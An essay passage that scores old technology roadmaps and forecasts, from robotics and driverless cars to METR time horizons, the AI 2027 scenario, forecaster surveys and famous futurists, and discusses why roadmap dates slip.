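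The blog post *Adaptable and Reconfigurable Robotics Assembly* (January 2011) lists milestones for driving and assembly in almost the same words as the 2013 edition. These milestones very probably come from the 2009 roadmap, so the table counts them from 2009.

| Milestone | Set | Due | What happened | Slip ratio or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in any modern town with lit and marked roads, as safely as a person | 2009 | 2014 | Driverless taxis in limited areas from 2020 | 2.2 if limited areas count, otherwise above 3.2 |
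| Drive in any city and on unpaved roads | 2009 | 2019 | Not by late 2025 | Above 1.6 |
| Drive anywhere a person can | 2009 | 2024 | Not by late 2025 | Above 1.0 |
| Set up basic assembly of a new product in under 24 hours | 2009 | 2014 | Robot makers claim this for simple tasks | Too vague |
| Simple robot hands that grasp robustly | 2013 | 2018 | Common in warehouses, but "robust" has no number | Too vague |
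| Hands with ten or more joints and limited dexterity | 2013 | 2023 | A laboratory hand turned a Rubik's cube in 2019 | Partly met, early |
| After-school robotics in every public secondary school | 2013 | 2018 | Many schools had none | Missed |

Whether the first driving milestone has been met depends on how strictly the word "any" is read. The encyclopedia article *Self-driving car* reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, became the first company to offer rides in driverless taxis in 2020. Because Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has chosen, a strict scorer would say the 2014 milestone was still unmet more than a decade later.

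In three successive editions of its roadmap, Christensen's group put the second driving milestone, driving in any city and on unpaved roads, ten years away. The date was 2019 in the first edition, 2023 in the second and, according to Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016), 2026 in the third. The milestone also became easier to meet, because the first edition specified off-road capability and the later ones only "limited" capability.

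Yet UC San Diego, where Christensen worked by 2016, announced that self-driving cars had progressed far faster than the 2013 edition predicted. Faster progress should have brought the date closer, but it moved back by three years. Perhaps the group was impressed by test drives in good conditions but still did not know how long unpaved roads would take. Christensen also told an audience that children born in 2016, who turn 16 in 2032, would never have to learn to drive.

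The 2013 edition does set some numerical targets, in a plan for greener factories. Manufacturers were to cut the energy a process needed to 90 percent of its 2010 level within five years, 50 percent within ten and 10 percent within fifteen. That meant saving 10 percent in the first five years, 44 percent of the remaining energy use in the next five and 80 percent of what was left in the last five. Savings usually get harder once engineers have made the easy ones, and melting metal takes a minimum amount of heat however efficient the factory is. The targets look like round numbers chosen to show rising ambition, which fits Brundage's impression.

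A robot hand achieved limited dexterity in the laboratory four years ahead of the planned date, but it failed too often for factory work. In 2019 OpenAI trained a hand with more than 20 joints to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded in about 60 percent of attempts at a moderately scrambled cube and 20 percent at the hardest scrambles.

### The 2019 roadmap for AI research

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) appeared four years after Brundage noted that AI researchers had no national roadmap. It came out of three workshops on the field's core technical areas. Its stated purpose is to set research priorities through 2039 and recommend ways to support them, which makes it more like the 2009 additive manufacturing roadmap than the chip industry's tables.

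About a third of that time has passed, and progress has been very uneven. Language models have gone from writing passable paragraphs to solving research-level mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that a computer can mark. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier, compared with a best score of about 5 percent in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Driverless taxis started a year after the roadmap and still cover limited areas.

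AI has advanced faster in reasoning than in robotics, probably in part because mistakes during training do less harm. A company can let a model fail at a million mathematics problems overnight and train it on the results, but it can't do that with cars in traffic. A planner in 2019 who assumed a single rate of progress for all of AI would have underestimated progress in reasoning or overestimated it in robotics.

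### OpenAI's research intern

Since then, the most prominent dates for AI have come from companies. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company might completely fail to meet these targets.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. If we accept the claim, the slip ratio is 1.0.

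The system still needs a lot of help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. But a few days of work is much longer than eight hours, and the definition sets no limit on how much help is allowed. If a researcher corrects the system's approach three times in a day, part of the result is the researcher's work. Brundage similarly argued in 2015 that the more human work an AI result requires, the less progress it represents.

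There is also no outside check, since OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, and then announced the result. IBM also set its own goals for its quantum processors and announced the results, but a buyer could at least count the qubits. In a stronger test, an independent group would give the system research tasks that OpenAI hadn't seen and report how many it finished without help.

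If OpenAI meets the first date, that will be only modest evidence that it will meet the second. In October 2025 the intern was 11 months away, and OpenAI already sold agents that could write software for hours. The automated researcher was 29 months away. If it has to choose its own questions and recognise when a result is wrong, it will need abilities that the intern's definition leaves to people. OpenAI may be in the same situation as IBM, which met its early processor dates while the error correction it needs for 2029 remained unproven.

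### METR's time horizon

Most people who predict dates for AI milestones today start from a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models try the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

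| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

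The horizon has grown exponentially, so a forecaster needs only a starting point and a doubling time to project a date. The doubling time depends on the years used. METR's January table gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the series since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, a model would reach that horizon in January 2027 at the fastest rate, in spring 2027 with a doubling time of four months, and in January 2028 at the slowest rate. The choice of period alone therefore moves the date by a year. The same problem arose with fuel cell costs, where the estimate for 2011 could point to 2014 or 2023.

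The starting point is uncertain too, because METR has too few hard tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the tests can show that its horizon is long but not how long. New tasks are expensive because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one. As of early October 2026, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, so the trend that forecasters rely on most stops before the newest models.

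### AI 2027

The best-known dated plan for AI is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, AI systems take over the coding at an AI company early in 2027. By the end of the year they have helped to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. The scenario includes many numbers and dates, so it is much easier to check than most of the robotics milestones.

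Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It measures progress as a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace for the numerical predictions was about 0.65, which corresponds to a slip ratio of about 1.5, because the slip ratio is the inverse of the pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, although the graders admit that some described things that were already true.

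Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. The project's estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research was also lower than the scenario's, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate for the start of 2025.

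The comparison with METR's trend produced two results because the published forecast graph contained an error. AI models' time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the underlying forecasting model. The second figure may better reflect how well the forecasters understood the trend, but anyone scoring the published document has to use the first, because readers saw that graph.

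The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged within categories first, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. A simple mean of all 15 numerical predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The project preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule and which it considered less central. This choice is reasonable, but the project made it after seeing the results.

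In July 2026 the project revised its overall estimate to closer to 75 percent. The scenario ends 32 months after publication, at the end of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 49 months and end in May 2029. At 75 percent, they would take 43 months and end in November 2028. In its first grading, the project put the end in mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

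Neither calculation tests whether the later events will happen. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about further increases in scores, computing power and revenue, which were already rising. The predictions for 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the pace of progress before that starts may be a poor guide to what follows.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, partly because METR's horizons were doubling faster.

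An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario shows a different result. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or couldn't be tested yet. Its compiler agreed that most predictions about capabilities were running late, but thought those about security and government were on time or early. For example, the scenario places an AI with expert hacking abilities in early 2027. The compiler judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, reached that level about a year sooner.

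The two gradings measure different things. A prediction can be "on track" at a pace of 0.8 or 1.2, and some of the tracker's 27 favourable results were for predictions that had not come due, so they can't be turned into a pace or a hit rate. The tracker's observation about risks is still useful, because a planner who assumed everything in the scenario would happen a third slower would have prepared too late for AI hackers.

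Some of the scenario's predictions for 2026 can already be checked. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) suggests that Anthropic passed this by the end of July, though the report relies on a single unnamed source. The scenario also values the leading company at $2.5 trillion. In September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

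A third prediction may be impossible to score. At the scenario's pace, AI models should be able to do tasks that take a person about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but METR trusts its current measurements only for much shorter tasks.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

A small team wrote *AI 2027*, so comparing its predictions with those of a larger group is useful. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

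| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
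| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because around the time of the survey OpenAI announced a model, o3, that scored 24 percent on that benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the starting point to 72 percent.

The forecasters were not a typical group. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Only one of their five forecasts was clearly too high and two were clearly too low, even though that expectation could have made them too optimistic about the test scores. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a person's accuracy over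 one year is little help in judging whose long-range date is right.

The forecasters were furthest off on hacking and revenue. Few of those who explained their Cybench forecast had extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores. Many also assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, but it grew 4.8 times. The starting figure was out of date too, though even tripling the correct $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

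SWE-bench Verified was the one test on which they overestimated progress, as *AI 2027* had. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Epoch AI thought this explanation unlikely, since earlier studies had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct answers, which is 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that hadn't seen the answers in training would have struggled to score much above 84 percent, so it was very unlikely to reach the forecasts of 85 and 88 percent.

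Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped its fourth category, persuasion, partway through the year, so nobody could score that forecast.

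Panels of more sceptical experts have been less accurate in predicting AI test scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025, which gives slip ratios of 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.4 for the AI experts. The institute now surveys a different panel, and it wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

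### Why test scores run ahead of use

The AI milestones that came earlier than the panels predicted were mostly tests with clear questions and automatic marking. Companies can train their systems on similar questions millions of times, and have a commercial reason to, because customers compare the scores. The panels' errors on these tests therefore do not justify moving all AI dates earlier.

Epoch AI notes that the machine learning problems in RE-Bench give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. Researchers at an AI company, by contrast, work with millions of lines of existing code and may wait weeks to find out whether an idea was any good. An AI can therefore beat the expert score on RE-Bench even though its users still can't hand it a research project.

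Reliability is another part of the gap. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it completes 16-hour tasks half the time, it can complete tasks of about 5 hours 80 percent of the time and tasks of about 14 minutes 99 percent of the time. The length of task it can be trusted with therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Jobs also combine abilities that researchers test separately. Brundage gave the example of a customer service worker, who needs both language and perception. One system might do well at language and another at perception, but an employer can't replace the worker until somebody combines the two in a working system.

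The clearest evidence for the gap between benchmark scores and practical benefit comes from an experiment METR ran with early-2025 tools. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI help on real tasks by experienced open-source programmers. The tasks took about 19 percent longer with AI, even though the best models were already solving most of the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark. Newer tools are much better, and when Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding output. But the programmers in METR's trial also believed AI was speeding them up, so surveys like Anthropic's probably overstate the benefit.

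The main evidence on the other side is revenue, which grew about twice as much as even these optimistic forecasters expected. Customers evidently found AI worth paying for before it could work unsupervised. Supervised use suits software because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does any harm. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't catch the car's mistakes in the same way, which helps explain why coding tools spread around the world in a few years while Waymo was still adding one city at a time.

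## How often old technology forecasts came true

The roadmaps covered so far may be unrepresentative. Researchers have scored several larger collections of old predictions, but these offer only a partial check because most are forecasts by individuals rather than roadmap milestones. The accuracy figures range from about 3 to 89 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

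### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported how eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

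The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and no more than 50 percent were correct in any other field.

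Averaging the ratings has odd effects. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is exactly 2 and it passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened yet. The judges also disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true, so the 45 percent figure is rough.

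Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted Albright's ratings and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83 percent.

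Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He was less sure that 45 percent was a bad result in itself, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

### Military technology in 2020

Forecasts of military technology from the 1990s appear to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about 2020, made 20 to 29 years in advance. They came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. At least four of a panel of ten senior US Army scientists rated each statement.

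A technology counted if anyone in the world had a complete system that had passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one even experimentally. Judges scored each statement from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, and finished by 2018, about two years before the forecast period ended. The average score was 0.76. Because it includes partial credit, this is not the share of statements that came true.

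Kott and Perconti found the same divide as Albright. The 38 statements about information technology, such as sensors, hacking and command systems, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical technology, such as vehicles, armour and weapons, averaged 0.65. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, chance would produce a gap this large about 0.4 percent of the time when half-true statements count as hits, and 3.5 percent when they don't. The evidence is a bit weaker than this because some statements overlap. For example, two describe munitions that find a tank by themselves.

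Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets had the lowest average of any category, 0.50, but some of them contradict each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected a laser on an aircraft that could destroy another aircraft. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns, so at most seven of the nine statements in this category could have come true. This explains little of the overall gap, because dropping one failed statement from each pair would raise the average for physical technology only from 0.65 to about 0.68.

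Kott and Perconti also edited the forecasts before anyone judged them. They left out vague statements, which made scoring easier, and removed caveats, so "possible if the research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". Removing caveats is unfair to a cautious forecaster, who may have thought the chance was only 30 percent.

### Earlier studies

The least encouraging of the earlier studies that Kott and Perconti summarise is by Fye and colleagues, from 2013. They found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more ahead. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016.

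Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by this study's comparison with random guessing (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019), so it is hard to say how much better than chance the forecasters did.

William Halal's TechCast project also forecasts dates, specifically when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. Halal reported average errors of +3 and −1 years on ten-year forecasts. A three-year delay on a ten-year forecast gives a slip ratio of 1.3, which would just pass Fye's test, so Halal's forecasts look much more accurate than Fye's sample. However, experts apparently judged whether a technology had reached 30 percent, and they may have been generous.

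A third study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, covers 18 scenarios for mental health care. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72 percent. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably did better than chance. But 18 predictions about mental health care are not much evidence about technology in general.

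### Two readings of the famous futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked whether people who think seriously about the distant future are usually wrong. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and people often replied that nobody can predict so far ahead. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts.

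Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and graded hundreds of predictions as right, wrong or ambiguous. For predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

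Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave each of these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The undated predictions can show whether a writer had the right idea, but not whether he got the timing right.

One critic of this reading graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found far lower accuracy. The critic took each prediction as written and counted near misses as misses. Of the futurists whose predictions were specific enough to score, the best got 10 percent right. Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed 86 percent accuracy, got 4 out of 59, or 7 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku got about 3 percent. Most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse.

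Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record more favorably, somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He relied on two projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Roughly as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were at least weakly false. Among the predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. When the critic averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions for 2019, only 3 had an average closest to plain "true".

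Karnofsky and the critic disagree mainly about what to measure. Karnofsky asks whether a thoughtful person can say something non-obvious about the distant future and be right reasonably often, while the critic asks whether anyone could have relied on the predictions as written. The critic's question matters to a company deciding when to build a factory, because a good idea with the wrong date could bankrupt it. Karnofsky's question is closer to what a foundation needs to know when choosing which subjects to study.

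The critic did find better forecasters among people with deep knowledge of their field, such as Microsoft executives in the early 1990s, whose memos predicted the internet's future well. But the critic picked these examples from memory, knowing they had turned out right, so they are weak evidence that experts forecast better.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

The military forecasts show how much the rule matters, because we can score the same 81 statements in several ways.

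| Rule for a hit | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely true | 56–59 | 69–73% |
| More than half true | 59 | 73% |
| At least half true | 66 | 81% |
| Promising direction for research | At least 72 | 89% |

The first row is a range because Kott and Perconti report that ten statements got partial credit, and only seven of these scored exactly half. The other three could have scored above half, so between 56 and 59 of the 59 statements above half were entirely true.

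One of the statements is that a combat aircraft would use tilt-rotors, which swivel so that the aircraft can take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. American forces have flown a tilt-rotor aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, since 2007, but mainly to carry troops and supplies. Most of the judges who rated this statement gave it 0.5, so it is a hit only if half-true statements count.

Kott and Perconti counted a statement towards the 89 percent in the last row if its field had made significant progress and people were still investing in it, which is a much easier test than whether the forecast came true. By that test, the US Energy Department's missed target for hydrogen storage would count as a hit, since engineers improved the tanks and still work on them. Kott and Perconti judged the statements themselves, and they were the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory,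 which does research of this kind.

Rules for scoring timing can matter even more. Three of the solar roadmaps' capacity milestones were due in 2020. Two were set in 2001, for 15 GW in the United States and 70 GW worldwide, and the third was set in 2010, for 200 GW worldwide. Solar capacity passed all three early, so the hit rate is 100 percent if a milestone only has to be met by its date.

Fye's rule counts a milestone as an error if it arrives too early. The 70 GW milestone had to arrive between about 2014 and 2026, but the world passed it in 2011. The 200 GW milestone came in 2015, before its window of 2017 to 2023. The American milestone, passed in 2014, is right on the edge of its window, so either none or one of the three forecasts counts as correct. The deadline rule suits a buyer who is happy to get cheap solar power early, but Fye's rule is better for a company that has to decide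 when to expand its factories.

The hit rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard predictions. A forecaster who gets 90 percent of easy predictions right and 10 percent of hard ones can score anywhere from 10 to 90 percent overall, depending on how many of each she makes. One of Heinlein's correct predictions, for example, was that nobody would invent time travel, which is weak evidence that he could forecast spacecraft. Arb tried to allow for this by grading each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

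Judges also know how things turned out, which can affect how they read a vague sentence. Someone who has seen small armed drones on the news will probably read them into a forecast from 1996, even if the forecaster meant something else. Hindsight can also lead judges to give a good prediction too little credit, because it looks obvious once everyone owns the product.

In 1949 Heinlein predicted that "a giant radar net" run by an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as correct, partly because planes have autopilots. When a reader of Karnofsky's article objected that Heinlein meant central control by computer, one of Arb's researchers agreed to change the grade to "ambiguous". The reader would have called it a complete miss. Judges who agree about how air traffic control works can therefore grade this prediction anywhere from correct to a complete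 miss, depending on how strictly they read it.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested how repeatable such grades are by having a language model grade the predictions in an article by Asimov. Ten predictions matched ones that Arb had graded. The model gave seven of them the same grade and was generally harsher than Arb. Ten predictions are too few to measure the disagreement well, but changing a few grades in every ten could easily lower a hit rate from 50 percent to 35 percent.

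### Roadmaps that aim to change policy

A roadmap can also be scored by what it persuades people to do. *Technology roadmaps* (Jeffrey, Sedgwick and Robinson, 2013), a University of Edinburgh study, judged the success of four renewable energy roadmaps by how far each one's target organisation had turned the roadmap's objectives into actions or policies. The study concluded that a new type of roadmap had emerged, in which several organisations, often from a whole sector, try to persuade a government to adopt their recommendations.

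By this measure, the British synthetic biology roadmap did well, because it led to research centres and a seed fund. The 2009 robotics roadmap would also do well if its authors were right that it brought about a government research programme, even though driverless cars missed its dates. A funder may reasonably care more about this kind of success than about dates, but a planner can't use it to predict when the technology will arrive.

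### What the larger samples add

The chosen roadmaps don't look unusually bad next to these samples. The US Energy Department met two of the six hydrogen milestones due by 2010, and only one of the seven dated goals in the main synthetic biology table was met on time. Albright's panel judged that about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's list had come true, and 14 percent of the long-range forecasts in Fye's study succeeded. The comparison is loose because each study judged success by a different rule. Forecasts of military technology scored much higher, so low hit rates are not inevitable.

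Forecasts about information technology came true more often than forecasts about other technologies. This pattern is the best supported, because Albright found it and so did Kott and Perconti, with different forecasters, decades and judges. Albright's explanation was that computers and communication had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The chip roadmap's accurate figures for transistor density fit this explanation well.

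But part of the gap may come from the wording. A forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" is easier to satisfy than one of human hibernation, and large companies already used computers in 1967. Whether a technology improves steadily also seems to matter more than whether it handles information. Chip clock speeds stopped rising, while solar panels, a physical technology, kept getting cheaper for decades.

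The samples contain much less evidence about timing. Albright's panel and the Army scientists asked whether something existed by about the due date, so a technology that arrived 15 years early scored the same as one that arrived on time. Only Fye and Halal tested the dates themselves, and their results differ widely. Kurzweil's predictions, all made in 1999, were clearly less accurate at 20 years than at ten. It is reasonable to trust long-range dates less than short-range ones, but we can't tell from these studies how much less for a particular technology.

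They also don't give a hit rate for AI forecasts. The 80 percent rate for information technology doesn't necessarily apply to AI, because most of the successful forecasts were about cheaper, more widespread versions of things that already existed, such as computers and satellites. Someone who predicts that a machine will do a scientist's job also has to know which abilities the job needs and how to build them.

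Karnofsky argues that today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because today's forecasters spend thousands of hours weighing evidence and state probabilities. In a comment on his article, the AI researcher John Wentworth guessed that today's forecasts would turn out somewhat worse, because people who write formal reports try to look respectable as well as to be right. The old samples can't settle this because hardly any of the forecasters in them worked the way Karnofsky describes.

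The samples also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti considered this a serious gap, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that never arrived. Even if 76 percent of forecast AI systems arrived on time, planners would still not know how often an important system would arrive without warning.

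## Why roadmap dates are missed

Fuel cells, synthetic yeast and error-corrected quantum computers all fell behind schedule, while solar panels were ahead of theirs. The reasons for the delays were partly different, and can't be learned from a count of missed dates. The causes also overlap. For instance, a programme that loses its funding will probably be late on every step.

### Steps that must all succeed

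Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being on time. If the steps are independent, meaning that a delay in one doesn't change the chance of a delay in the others, the chance that all five are on time is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. An author who checks each step separately will find each one reasonable, even though the plan as a whole will probably slip.

Engineers who work on several parts side by side have the same problem if the product needs every part. If four parts each have a 50 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four will be is only about 6 percent (0.5^4). If each part is equally likely to be on time or a year late, the average part is six months late. But the product has to wait for its slowest part, so on average it is more than 11 months late.

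Hydrogen cars depended on several advances at once. GAO lists four technical challenges that the US Energy Department had to overcome before anyone could use hydrogen on a large scale: producing it cheaply, storing it in the car, delivering it to drivers, and making fuel cells cheap and durable. Success with the fuel cell alone would not have given carmakers a product. The storage milestone itself required a tank that met limits on weight, volume and cost together. O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston (2021), in *Agile Roadmapping*, warn that policymakers who commission roadmaps may not understand how much the activities on them depend on one another.

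The steps of a programme are rarely independent, since they share a budget and often a scientific theory. Suppose funding is equally likely to be good or bad, and each step has a 95 percent chance of being on time with good funding and 65 percent with bad. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are on time is 44 percent, compared with 33 percent if they were independent, because delays tend to occur together. If a single cause made all the steps either on time or late, the chance would be 80 percent. But when steps compete for a fixed budget, managers may keep one on time by delaying another, and the chance can fall below 33 percent.

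The 33 percent is the chance that every step is on time. The chance of meeting the final date may be slightly higher, because when steps come one after another, a team that finishes early can give the next team a head start. People may not do this often. In a classroom survey reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students said they finished about three-quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. If researchers behave like students, time saved on one step will rarely make up for delays on others.

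Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too pessimistic. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They split the question into ten events, gave each a probability between 16 and 95 percent, and multiplied these to get 0.4 percent. They admit that a framework like this is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even ten probabilities of 80 percent multiply to only 11 percent.

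Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two mistakes that would make such a result too low. One is to overlook alternative routes. If engineers have two independent routes and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. The other is to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, companies would build chip factories much faster in a world that was close to such an AI than they do today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both mistakes, though the second is hard to check because nobody has seen a world in which those earlier steps have succeeded.

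### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to believe that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. As Buehler and colleagues summarise the theory, planners can use information about the task itself, such as what has to be done and in what order, or about how long similar tasks took. They tend to rely on the first kind and imagine a sequence of steps that leads to the finish. That sequence usually leaves out delays because each one is unlikely, even though at least one is very likely to happen.

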